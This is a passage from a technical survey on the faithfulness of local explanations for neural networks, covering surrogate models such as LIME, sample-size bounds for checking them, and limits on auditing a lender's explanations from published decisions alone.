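Other work also finds bias. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that two common neighbour-based estimators underestimate the true dimension by more as it rises, while the number of input features hardly affects the error. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats such estimates as lower bounds because an accurate estimate would need a sample that grows exponentially with $k$. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) presents an estimator that reduces the bias but still makes significant errors on small samples in high dimensions.

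Some dimension estimators have an upper limit that doesn't depend on the data. With 20 neighbours, one that *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) describes can't return more than about 4.3.

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on 6,742 images of the digit 1. Their estimates ranged from 7.9 to 84.7, and six were 13 or below. The 84.7 only weakly supports the diffusion model's figure of 66, because the same estimator gave 25.7 for pictures of a sculpted face that vary in only three ways, two in camera position and one in lighting. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) found that reducing the resolution of MNIST images can lower their estimated dimension.

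The higher estimates are more credible as counts of all the directions in which digits vary, but $10^{106}$ probably overstates the number of cells. The diffusion method also counts directions in which pixels change by much less than the cell width of 0.2, and these add few cells. A practitioner could test coverage directly, without estimating $k$, by counting how many new images are within 0.1 of some stored image in every pixel. The other new images have no guarantee at this tolerance.

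### Accurate on the data, wrong beside it

A low $k$ doesn't help an applicant who asks about a point off the data. Suppose the loan network is exactly the letter's formula, $0.42 + 0.10u - 0.06v$, and every extra 10,000 euros of income comes with a debt ratio 10 points lower. Then $v = -u$ for all applicants, and the surrogates $0.42 + 0.16u$ and $0.42 - 0.16v$ both have no error on any of them, although the second doesn't use income. An applicant who trusts the first surrogate and earns 10,000 euros more, with the same debt ratio, expects 0.58 but gets 0.52 from the network.

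LIME has the opposite problem, because its random perturbations mostly move inputs away from the data. If we add random noise of equal size to all 784 pixels, on average only a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length lies in directions in which the data vary, which is 1.7% for $k = 13$ and 19% for $k = 152$. LIME therefore fits the network's behaviour mainly on inputs that the low-dimensional bound doesn't cover.

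The network's behaviour may also be much more complex away from the data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* compares natural images of a concept with the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that concept. Even the lower bounds on the dimension of this set are far higher than the dimension of the natural images. If $L$ is valid on the whole cube, the bound for constants still applies away from the data, but for scores between 0 and 1 it soon becomes too weak to be useful.

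### Training networks that are easier to explain

Training can lower $L$ or $\beta$, but lowering $L$ does little to reduce the size of a grid of constants unless $L$ becomes very small. At $L = 0.4$ the grid still needs two cells per axis, or $10^{236}$ in total. At $L = 0.2$ one constant is enough, but only because the output varies by at most 0.2 over the whole cube. A single linear surrogate is enough once $\beta \le 8\varepsilon/d$, about 0.001 here, even if the network is steep.

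*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) also penalises nonlinearity rather than steepness. At each training input, its method, ExpO, samples nearby points, fits a linear formula to the network's outputs, and adds the mean squared error of that fit to the training loss. The table gives the squared error of LIME's surrogates near test inputs, and the network's own squared prediction error, with and without the penalty. Outputs have variance 1.

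| Dataset | Features | Surrogate error, without → with | Prediction error, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 7 | 0.041 → 0.011 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Housing | 11 | 0.140 → 0.057 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| Red wine quality | 11 | 0.033 → 0.0025 | 0.65 → 0.64 |
| Music | 69 | 0.112 → 0.066 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| MSD (song release years) | 90 | 0.117 → 0.029 | 0.583 → 0.557 |
| Communities | 102 | 0.110 → 0.079 | 0.49 → 0.46 |

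The surrogates became more accurate with little or no loss of predictive accuracy in the networks. The networks had therefore not simply become flat, since a flat network would predict badly. Ordinary penalties on the size of the weights had no such effect. But ExpO reduces an average error on sampled points, so it gives no worst-case guarantee.

The computation ExpO requires grows with the cube of the number of features, reaching about 500 million operations per training input for 784 features. A variant that perturbs one randomly chosen feature at a time needs less computation, but on average it improved the surrogates less. It also misses some interactions. For example, the product $z_1 z_2$ is linear in each feature separately, so it incurs no penalty, even though no linear formula matches it.

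Plumb and colleagues also tested whether the improvement helps people. Participants used explanations to raise a predicted house price to a target, changing one feature at a time. The 54 participants whose data were kept needed an average of 8.0 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. The task resembles the one facing the refused applicant, except that participants could request a new explanation after every step.

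### Robust and smooth networks

A 1-Lipschitz network has $L \le 1$ in the Euclidean norm by construction, because no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained such networks with a loss from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. The sign of the output gives the class, so every input in the open ball of radius $|f(x)|$ around $x$ gets the same decision as $x$. This constant decision on the ball is a local explanation with a local loss of zero. If $f(x) = 0.5$ for a 784-pixel image, the ball includes changes of almost 0.5 to one pixel, or almost 0.018 to every pixel.

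Serrurier and colleagues also prove that for an ideally trained network and well-separated classes, following the gradient from $x$ for a distance of $|f(x)|$ leads exactly to the decision boundary. Because the slope can't exceed 1, the output must change at a constant rate along that line, so the tangent surrogate is exact there. Özkan and Hirsch found that ordinary training added kinks along this kind of path.

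The constraint reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. The constrained network classified 96% of cat and dog pictures correctly, compared with 98% for an ordinary one. On ImageNet it reached 67%, or 70% with twice as many parameters, compared with 75% for an ordinary network. Training took three to six times as long. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports similar accuracy for constrained and ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, but both reached only about 78%, well below the record of 99.37% that Pope and colleagues listed in 2021.

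The reported fidelity gains are harder to interpret. Serrurier and colleagues use μ-Fidelity, the correlation between the importance an explanation assigns to pixels and the drop in the network's score when those pixels are replaced. For gradient explanations on ImageNet, it rose from 0.004 to 0.240 when pixels were replaced with random noise. A correlation doesn't bound the difference between $f$ and $g$, and *Sparks of Explainability* found that even severely degrading a network left its μ-Fidelity unchanged.

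Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, smoothed the network instead of constraining its slope, replacing each ReLU with the softplus function $\tfrac1b\ln(1+e^{bt})$, which approaches a ReLU as $b$ grows. The softplus has a second derivative of at most $b/4$, so the network has a finite $\beta$ on any bounded region.

Gradient explanations of image networks often look grainy. SmoothGrad reduces the grain by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input, but the average no longer describes the original network exactly. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) analyses this as a trade-off between stability and fidelity. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the grain by the explanation's average spatial frequency and called the change caused by smoothing the "explanation gap". A ReLU network's plain gradient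 scored 0.390, and SmoothGrad lowered this to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. The plain gradient of a softplus network with $b = 0.9$ scored 0.202 with no gap.

A gap of zero doesn't guarantee that an explanation is a faithful surrogate over a region, though. The plain gradient has no gap by definition, however quickly the slope changes nearby. The frequency measure also ignores position, so an explanation that highlights the right pattern in the wrong part of the image could have a gap of zero. It is also unclear how much accuracy is lost, because Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a preset accuracy for each dataset, which they note ReLU networks usually reached sooner.

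### Estimating L and β for a given network

A layer's norm is the most it can stretch a distance, and the product of the layer norms is an upper bound on $L$. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* uses this bound, which is always valid but can be very loose. For example, a ReLU network with ten hidden layers can pass its input through unchanged, because $t = \sigma(t) - \sigma(-t)$. Its true $L$ is 1, but the product of its layer norms is 1,024. With ten features, overestimating $L$ by that factor would multiply the number of grid cells by about $10^{30}$.

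A practitioner can get a lower bound on the network's steepest slope by computing the gradient at many sampled inputs and taking the largest norm. This norm is the sum of absolute slopes if distances are measured by the largest coordinate difference. Sampling can miss steep places. For example, if a ten-feature network is flat except for a bump in one of the 9.8 million cells, a million random samples miss the bump about 90% of the time.

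For a softplus network with one hidden layer, output weights $a_i$ and input weight vectors $w_i$, the curvature bound satisfies

$$\beta \le \frac b4 \sum_i |a_i|\,\|w_i\|^2.$$

This bound can also be loose, because positive and negative terms may cancel. Sampling pairs of inputs and dividing the change in gradient by the distance between them gives a lower bound.

For a ReLU network, the sampled value of $\beta$ depends on the spacing between the paired inputs. In the version of the loan curve with a kink every 200 euros, each kink lowers the income slope by 0.0012. Pairs of incomes 200 euros apart give $\beta \approx 0.06$, as for the smooth curve. Pairs 2 euros apart give 6 if a kink lies between them and 0 otherwise. The wider spacing better reflects how far a linear formula will drift over thousands of euros. But it doesn't yield a valid $\beta$, so the bound $\beta r^2/2$ becomes an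 estimate that the practitioner has to check against the network.

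## Checking average fidelity by querying the network

Anyone who can query the network can measure a surrogate's average error without knowing $L$ or $\beta$. The check has four steps:

1. Fix the surrogate $g$, the region $R$ and a distribution on $R$.
2. Draw $n$ new points independently from that distribution.
3. Query the network at each point and record the error. For a classifier, this is 1 if $f$ and $g$ decide differently and 0 if they agree. For a score, it is $|f-g|$.
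4. Report the average of the recorded errors, with a margin and a confidence level.

### How many points are enough

Suppose that every recorded error $X_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and let $p$ be the true average error. For any $s > 0$, Markov's inequality limits the chance that the sample average $\bar X$ is too high by $t$ or more:

$$P(\bar X - p \ge t) \le e^{-snt}\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{s(X_1-p)}\big)^n \le e^{-snt+ns^2/8}.$$

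The last step uses a lemma of Hoeffding's, by which the expectation in brackets is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ for any quantity confined to an interval of length 1. Choosing $s = 4t$ makes the right side as small as possible, $e^{-2nt^2}$. Averages that are too low obey the same bound, so

$$P(|\bar X - p| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance that the estimate differs from the true average by $t$ or more is at most $\delta$ if the number of points $n$ is at least $\ln(2/\delta)/(2t^2)$. For a margin of 0.05 and 99% confidence, that is $5.298/0.005$, or about 1,060 points.

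The number of features does not appear in this formula because each recorded error is a single number, whether the network has two inputs or 784. The grid of constants needed $10^{548}$ queries for an MNIST-sized input because it had to construct surrogates for the whole cube, while the check only estimates one average.

On the loan box, the gradient formula disagrees with the network on 4.1% of applicants, so 1,060 random points would show about 43 disagreements. Using Hoeffding's inequality, the lender could then report with 99% confidence that the local loss is below 9.1%. An exact binomial calculation on the same data gives a tighter interval, from about 2.7% to 5.9%, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the low variance of rare events.

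Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra points than narrowing the margin. Going from 99% to 99.9% confidence takes 461 more points, while reducing the margin from 0.05 to 0.01 takes 25 times as many. A lender that wants the margins on 1,000 letters all to hold at once can allow each letter a 0.001% chance of failure, which raises the number of points per letter to only 2,442.

For scores, a margin of 0.05 is often too coarse. The loan formula's average error is 0.01, and estimating it to within 0.001 would take 2.6 million queries if we knew only that errors lie between 0 and 1. If we know that no error can exceed $B$, the required number of queries is multiplied by $B^2$. The tangent bound $\beta d s^2/2$ guarantees an error of at most 0.06 on the loan box, which reduces the 2.6 million queries to about 9,500.

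### Errors that an average hides

If the surrogate is wrong on a share $q$ of the region, all $n$ points miss the errors with probability $(1-q)^n$. For $q = 0.1\%$ and 1,060 points, that probability is 35%. Even if the surrogate and the network agree at all 1,060 points, the check only shows, with 99% confidence, that the local loss is below 0.43%. It would take 45 million queries to have a 99% chance of hitting a bump in one of 9.8 million cells. Even a large error barely changes the average if it is rare, since an error of 0.9 on a thousandth of the region adds only 0.0009. Only a proof over the whole region can rule such errors out.

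The result also depends on the distribution. Suppose the reader cares about a subset $A$ of the region, which has probability $P(A)$ under the tested distribution. The average error in $A$ can't exceed the overall average divided by $P(A)$. The loan letter reaches this limit because all its errors lie in the 13.3% of the box that its formula approves. Dividing the overall error of 4.1% by 13.3% gives the 31% error rate among those applicants.

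The lender can test this group directly by generating random applicants, computing the formula's score for each, and querying the network only about those the formula approves. The check still takes 1,060 queries, because evaluating the formula doesn't require the network.

### Reusing the points that produced the surrogate

Hoeffding's inequality requires the surrogate to be independent of the test points. A linear formula with 784 slopes and a constant can usually fit any 785 points exactly, whatever the network does between them. Fitting to more points reduces this problem only gradually. Suppose the features are normally distributed and the part of the output that no linear formula captures behaves like random noise. A formula fitted to 1,060 points by least squares then has a mean squared error of about a quarter of the noise variance on those points and nearly four times the noise variance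 on new ones.

Choosing among a few candidates is less harmful. A margin of 0.05 remains valid for the best of three fixed formulas if we replace $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(6/\delta)$, which raises the number of points from 1,060 to 1,280. Infinitely many candidates require a different argument that covers the whole class at once.

Koriche and colleagues prove such a result for linear explanations over yes/no features. They consider formulas that match the network at $x$ and have at most $k$ nonzero coefficients, none larger than 1 in absolute value, for a network with outputs between −1 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no such formula's average squared error, divided by 4, exceeds its value on the sample by more than $\varepsilon$ if the sample contains at least

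$$\frac{(k+1)^4}{4\varepsilon^2}\left(16\ln(2d)+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

points. Because the guarantee covers every formula in the class, it also covers the one that fits the sample best. For $k=5$, $d=100$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, this is about 2.9 million points. With a million features it is 7.6 million, because $d$ enters only through a logarithm.

Testing one finished formula of this kind, to the same margin and confidence, would take at most about 15,000 new points. The larger number also overestimates how many points are needed. When Koriche and colleagues fitted formulas to 5,000 points on each of 16 datasets, with up to 1,652 yes/no features, the average error on new points always stayed within 0.005 of the average error on the fitted points.

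### Faithful on average, wrong where it matters

The same experiments show that a low average error can tell the reader little about the error at $x$. Koriche and colleagues trained a network on each dataset and explained ten inputs per network, using five coefficients per explanation. They compared LIME with their own exact solver and fast approximate method, both of which force the formula to match the network at $x$. LIME's formula differed from the network's output at $x$ in all 160 cases. In seven of the 80 classification cases, the difference was more than 1, on a scale where the two classes are 2 apart.

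Relevance error counts only inputs with the same explanation score as $x$. For networks that output scores, it is the average squared difference between the network's outputs on those inputs and $f(x)$, divided by 4. The table compares the exact solver with LIME on new points.

| Dataset | Yes/no features | Fidelity error, exact | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, exact | Relevance error, LIME |
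|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Adult | 42 | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Communities and Crime | 367 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 1,652 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

On Nomao, LIME has the lower fidelity error, but of the inputs that its explanation treats like $x$, the network classifies 40% differently from $x$. Errors vary widely across the ten inputs (the standard deviations on Nomao are 0.125 and 0.244), so results for individual datasets are uncertain. However, LIME's relevance error was higher than the exact solver's on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other.

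Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size on four datasets. LIME did not improve with more data, and even with 100,000 points it had a higher relevance error than their methods had with 100.

Their bound on relevance error, $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times fidelity error, follows from the same $1/P(A)$ argument, where $A$ is the set of inputs with the same explanation score as $x$ and has probability at least $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$. At $\sigma = 1$, the setting used in these experiments, the factor is 4.8 for five coefficients. The bound is proved only for formulas that match the network at $x$, and LIME exceeded it on Cancer Drug Response, where its relevance error was 5.2 times its fidelity error.

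A practitioner can measure relevance error by generating random inputs and querying the network only on those with the same explanation score as $x$. At $\sigma = 1$ with five coefficients, at least one in 4.8 random inputs has the same score, so generating about 5,100 inputs yields enough for 1,060 queries. This method tests a given explanation, but finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is NP^PP-hard.

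### Estimating LIME's coefficients

Checking a surrogate is much easier than estimating the coefficients of the best one. For images, LIME's yes/no features are $d$ super-pixels, which are patches of similar colour. LIME creates each variant of the image by switching every super-pixel off with probability 1/2, replacing the patch with its average colour or another reference. The weighted fit then penalises large coefficients. Repeated runs on the same image can highlight different super-pixels.

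Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace this instability to the weights. They give a variant with $m$ super-pixels off a weight of $e^{-m/\sigma^2}$, and LIME's default for images is $\sigma = 0.25$. With 20 super-pixels, a typical variant has ten off and a weight of about $10^{-70}$. A variant with one off has a weight of $10^{-7}$, but only one variant in 50,000 has fewer than two off. In a sample of 1,000, the penalty therefore usually outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero.

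For networks with outputs between 0 and 1, Tan and colleagues prove that LIME's coefficients are within $\varepsilon$ of their limit, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of samples is at least a constant times

$$\varepsilon^{-2}\,d^5\,2^{4d}\,e^{4/\sigma^2}\log(4d/\delta).$$

This version is proved in their appendix; the theorem in the main text has larger exponents. For 20 super-pixels, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the expression exceeds $10^{61}$.

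The proposed remedy, GLIME-Binomial, moves LIME's weights into the sampling distribution. It keeps each super-pixel with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and weights all variants equally. The coefficients converge to the same limit, and the bound on the number of samples no longer has the factor $2^{4d}$. Both bounds give a sufficient number of samples, so comparing them doesn't prove that LIME needs more. But LIME's uniform sampling wastes almost all its queries when only variants close to the original have any weight.

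The factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$ remains, and at $\sigma = 0.25$ it is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. This casts doubt on some of the reported gains. Tan and colleagues explained 100 ImageNet images with ten random seeds each and measured, from 0 to 1, how much the top 20 super-pixels overlapped between seeds. At $\sigma = 0.25$, LIME scored about 0.4 even with over 2,000 samples, while GLIME-Binomial scored 0.95 with 128. But by the stated formula, GLIME-Binomial then switches off only one super-pixel in nine million, so nearly every sample would be a copy of the original image. A regression on identical copies gives every super-pixel the same coefficient, and a fixed rule for breaking ties would select the same 20 each time. At $\sigma = 0.5$, where about one super-pixel in 56 is off, GLIME-Binomial scored only 0.60 with 128 samples.

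Another variant, GLIME-Gauss, adds normally distributed noise to the image and needs no reference colour. It scored between 0.87 and 0.92 at every width tested. However, it converges to a different explanation from LIME's, so its stability isn't evidence of accurate estimates of LIME's coefficients.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, prove a bound for LIME that is polynomial in $d$. For a network whose output never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, a constant times

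$$\max(M, M^2)\,\varepsilon^{-2}\,d^7\,e^{4/\nu^2}\log(8d/\eta)$$

samples are enough, where $\nu$ is the width of the weighting and $\eta$ the permitted chance of failure. They leave out the penalty and use weights based on the cosine distance, which depend only on the share of super-pixels that are off. A variant with half of them off has a weight of 0.50 at $\nu = 0.25$, for any $d$, compared with $10^{-70}$ in the other analysis. This explains how one bound can be exponential and the other polynomial.

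With 72 super-pixels, $M = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 99% confidence, the polynomial bound still exceeds $10^{43}$ samples. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the bound is poor for large $d$ or small $\nu$. In an experiment on an MNIST digit, 1,000 samples were enough to bring LIME's coefficients close to the predicted limit.

The experiment used a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape extends over $p$ super-pixels, the coefficient of each approaches about $1/2^{p-1}$ as the number of samples grows. The linear formula with these limiting coefficients can be a bad surrogate for the detector. With $p = 5$, black as the reference colour and a wide weighting, it has an R² of only 0.16 and predicts 0.19 for the original image, where the detector outputs 1. Its root-mean-square error over the variants is still only 0.16, because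 the detector outputs 0 on 31 out of 32 of them. More samples would make the coefficients more stable without making the explanation more accurate.

### A limit on masked queries

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, look for the number of queries that any method would need to recover an explanation from masked inputs like LIME's. They treat the hidden explanation as a message and each query as one use of a noisy communication channel. Identifying which $k$ of $d$ features matter takes $\log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits. If a query supplies at most $C$ bits about the explanation, reliable recovery takes at least

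$$T \ge \frac{1}{C}\log_2\binom{d}{k}$$

queries. Karakaya and Ercetin adapt a theorem of Wolfowitz to show that if the required bits per query stay above $C$ as $T$ grows, the probability of choosing the wrong set approaches 1, even for methods with unlimited computing power.

If the output is a linear function of the mask plus normally distributed noise, $C$ is at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\text{signal variance}/\text{noise variance})$. When the signal variance is 100 times the noise variance, this limit is 3.3 bits per query. Finding ten relevant features among 784 takes 75 bits, so it needs at least 23 queries. If all 784 coefficients matter and each must be known to one part in 100, the minimum is about 1,565 queries. When the noise variance is ten times the signal variance, the two minimums rise to about 1,100 and 76,000 queries.

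Most networks return the same output every time for the same input, so the "noise" here is mainly the difference between the network's output and the linear formula's. Karakaya and Ercetin model this error as random Gaussian noise and justify the choice as a worst case that gives a lower bound on capacity. But an impossibility result needs an upper bound on capacity. If the error has a pattern that a method can exploit, recovery may be possible with fewer queries than the theorem's bound. The theorem therefore holds for networks with noisy outputs but only suggests a limit for deterministic ones.

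They also state a converse, that a search over all sets of $k$ features succeeds whenever the required rate is below $C$. This can't hold without a further condition. $C$ grows without limit as the noise shrinks, but with $k$ or fewer queries, most sets of $k$ features can reproduce the outputs exactly, so the search can't distinguish them. The capacity $C$ also includes information about the sizes of the coefficients, which doesn't identify the features.

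In a simulation with 12 features, two of them relevant, the full search began to succeed near the predicted number of queries. Lasso, a sparse regression similar to LIME's, needed more, and ordinary least squares needed the most. In another experiment, the "network" added up the brightness of the face in a photograph of an astronaut, plus noise. With 300 queries, the recovered map matched the face well with few super-pixels, got worse beyond about 150 and was almost useless near 300. Karakaya and Ercetin attribute this to the channel's capacity. But they used ridge regression, which estimates a coefficient for every super-pixel and has too little data once there are as many coefficients as queries, so a sparse method might have continued to work.

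Whatever the true minimum for recovering an explanation, checking one that somebody has already produced still takes 1,060 queries.

### When real data are scarce

So far the practitioner could generate as many test points as needed. They can't do this if the explanation has to be accurate on real applicants, whose distribution nobody knows exactly. Some explainers, such as MAPLE, fit all their explanations to one finite set of real inputs, reweighted towards each $x$. Li and colleagues study whether such explanations generalise to inputs outside that set.

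They use their mirrored version of neighbourhood fidelity, which tests the explanation of a nearby point $x'$ at a real input $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\text{ near }x}\big[(f(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2\big].$$

Despite the name, this is an error, so lower is better. If the squared errors lie between 0 and 1 and the explainer has never used a certain 1,060 applicants, Hoeffding's inequality applies to them directly, with one $x'$ drawn for each. The theorem of Li and colleagues is for the case where no such applicants are left over. With high probability, the error on unseen inputs is at most the error on the $m$ inputs used for fitting plus a term of order

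$$\rho\,\hat{\mathcal R}\,\ln m.$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal R}$ measures the flexibility of a single surrogate and typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. The disjointedness factor $\rho$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. If $p_i$ is the density of the neighbourhood around the $i$-th input, then

$$\rho = \int \sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m p_i(x')^2}\;dx'.$$

If all neighbourhoods are identical, the square root equals their common density, so $\rho = 1$. If none overlap, each contributes $1/\sqrt m$, so $\rho = \sqrt m$. This cancels the decrease in $\hat{\mathcal R}$ and makes the bound useless.

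Li and colleagues work out a simple case in which each neighbourhood contains a share $q$ of the data, which gives $\rho = 1/\sqrt q$. The product $\rho\hat{\mathcal R}$ is then of order $1/\sqrt{qm}$, where $qm$ is the number of data points in each neighbourhood. With 10,000 applicants, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, this is 0.1 if each neighbourhood contains 1% of the applicants and 1 if each contains a single applicant.

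High-dimensional neighbourhoods rarely overlap. Two images that differ by the full range in only four pixels are a distance of 2 apart. If each image's neighbourhood is formed by adding random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every pixel, the two neighbourhoods share about $10^{-23}$ of their probability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can become trivial for image datasets.

On several small regression datasets, $\rho$ grew only like $m^{0.2}$ at some neighbourhood widths, without a sharp rise in the explanations' error. In most cases, wider neighbourhoods also narrowed the gap between the error on fitted inputs and the error on unseen ones. Very small neighbourhoods can therefore make an explanation less accurate on new inputs, even though they make it easier to fit.

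The theorem bounds only the average fidelity over all explanations, so one applicant's letter can still be wrong. It assumes that separate data determined the network and the neighbourhoods. It also assumes that the explainer can obtain the network's output on every input in its sample and an explanation for any nearby point. An outside auditor who sees only published decisions and their explanations can obtain neither.

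## Auditing explanations from published decisions alone

A consumer group that collects loan letters can only compare each letter with the decisions that other applicants received, because it can't query the lender's network. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask how many decisions such an auditor needs to estimate the share of explanations that are unfaithful, meaning that their local loss is at least $\gamma$. The auditor receives $n$ random inputs from the data distribution, along with the network's decision and the explanation $(R_x, g_x)$ for each.

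To test the letter about incomes from 30,000 to 50,000 euros, the auditor looks for other applicants in that box and checks whether the formula predicts the lender's decisions on them. If there are none, the auditor cannot tell whether the lender made the letter up. The lender controls both the network and the explainer, and may prefer explanations that make its decisions look fair.

The estimate doesn't have to be exact. The tolerance $\varepsilon_1$ is the permitted relative error in the threshold $\gamma$, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the permitted absolute error in the share. With $\gamma = 5\%$ and both tolerances at 0.02, the estimate must be at least the share of explanations with a loss of 5.1% or more, minus 2 percentage points, and at most the share with a loss of 4.9% or more, plus 2 points.

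### Why sparse data reveal nothing

Suppose an explainer divides the inputs into a million boxes of equal mass, so that $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, and gives everyone the explanation "applicants in this box are approved". But the network refuses a few applicants in each box, scattered at random. The table describes two such networks.

| | Refusal rates, each in a quarter of the boxes | Average rate | Unfaithful explanations at γ = 4.5% |
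|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% | 5% | 50% |
| Network B | 1.84%, 5%, 5%, 8.16% | 5% | 75% |

The two sets of rates have the same average, average square and average cube. If a box has refusal rate $r$, two applicants in it are both refused with probability $r^2$, and three with probability $r^3$. Every pattern of up to three decisions in one box is therefore equally likely under both networks, so an auditor who never sees four applicants in the same box learns nothing about which network made the decisions. With 39,000 decisions, the chance that any box contains four is below 10%. Even four applicants in one box reveal very little, because A refuses all four with probability 0.001416% and B with probability 0.001425%.

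Requiring every explanation to agree with the decision it explains would not help the auditor, because each explanation would then follow from the box and the decision, both of which the auditor already has.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg generalise this idea to $2m$ rates per network. They take the rates from the roots of two polynomials that differ only in their constant term, which makes all averages of powers up to $2m-1$ agree. No region with fewer than $2m$ points then gives any information. Smaller tolerances allow a larger $m$, of order $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the larger of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. Their lower bound states that for every auditor there is a classifier and an explainer with locality $\lambda$ for which the auditor's estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 if

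$$n \le \frac{1}{2592\,\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-8\varepsilon}}.$$

The explainer can be as simple as the one above, with boxes as regions and constants as surrogates. In the example with four rates, the number of decisions needed grows like $(1/\lambda)^{3/4}$, and the exponent approaches 1 as $m$ increases.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Both tolerances are below 1/48 and $\gamma$ is below 1/3. The lemma behind the construction asks for $\gamma < 1/48$, but it only needs all the rates to be below 1, which $\gamma < 1/3$ already ensures.
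- For every possible input, at least one feature has probability zero of taking exactly that input's value. One continuous feature, such as a patient's weight, is enough.
- The locality $\lambda$ is below $\varepsilon_2^2$. This is too weak for one step of the proof, which as written needs $\lambda$ to be below about $\varepsilon_2^2/47$.

For $\varepsilon_1 = \varepsilon_2 = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, the formula gives about 2,100 decisions. Without the factor $\varepsilon$, it would give 42. The main proof omits this factor, but the theorem and a supporting lemma include it. The example with four rates shows that 39,000 decisions can be too few, so the published constants are far from the best possible.

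The difficulty also depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. The average local loss, which is the same for networks A and B, is much easier to estimate than the share above a threshold. Among 39,000 decisions, about 760 pairs of applicants share a box. Testing one applicant's explanation on the other in each pair would estimate the average local loss to within about 6 percentage points. This method requires the boxes to have equal mass. Otherwise, most pairs come from the boxes with the most mass, and the estimate mainly describes those.

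### An audit that works with enough data

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an algorithm that succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the sample is large enough:

1. Set aside $\frac{61}{\varepsilon_2^2}\ln\frac{12}{\delta}$ of the inputs, whose explanations the auditor will test.
2. For each of these explanations, find the remaining inputs that fall in its region. Skip the explanation if there are fewer than $k = \frac{1}{2\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}\ln\frac{176}{\varepsilon_2\delta}$.
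3. Otherwise, calculate how often the surrogate disagrees with the network's decisions on those inputs, and count the explanation as unfaithful if the share exceeds $\gamma$.
4. Report the share of unfaithful explanations among those tested.

The total number of inputs needed is at most

$$\frac{61}{\varepsilon_2^2}\ln\frac{12}{\delta} + \frac{k}{\lambda}\ln\frac{88k}{\varepsilon_2\delta}.$$

Up to logarithmic factors, this is of order $1/\varepsilon_2^2 + 1/(\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2)$, so for small tolerances both the lower and upper bounds grow roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

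The constants leave a huge gap between them. With $\gamma = 5\%$, $\delta = 5\%$, both tolerances at 0.02 and $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, the auditor tests about 836,000 explanations and needs six million points in each region, for a total of $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ decisions. The total is this large mainly because the auditor must distinguish a local loss of 4.9% from one of 5.1%. If the auditor only needs to distinguish 2.5% from 7.5%, and may be wrong by 5 percentage points about the share, $k$ drops to about 8,900 and the total to 175 billion.

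A better proof would reduce the total further. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg guarantee $k$ points in a region by splitting the data into $k$ blocks and requiring every block to contain at least one point from the region. Using a standard Chernoff bound on the number of points in the region instead reduces 175 billion to about 9.4 billion. At $\lambda = 0.0002$, the same audit would need about 47 million decisions.

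In practice, the auditor needs explanations only for the inputs set aside in step 1, and just the decisions for all the others. A single tiny region can make the bound very large, but the auditor can skip it. If 1% of explanations cover too few people to test, leaving them out changes the estimated share by at most one percentage point.

### Three spheres

How small the regions have to be depends on the network and the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which every accurate linear explanation has a tiny region. The data lie on three concentric spheres with radii $1-\alpha$, $1$ and $1+\beta$, a third on each. The classifier outputs $+1$ on the inner and outer spheres and $-1$ on the middle one. They prove that, for a point on the outer sphere, any explanation consisting of a ball and a linear classifier has a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most $3^{1-d}$.

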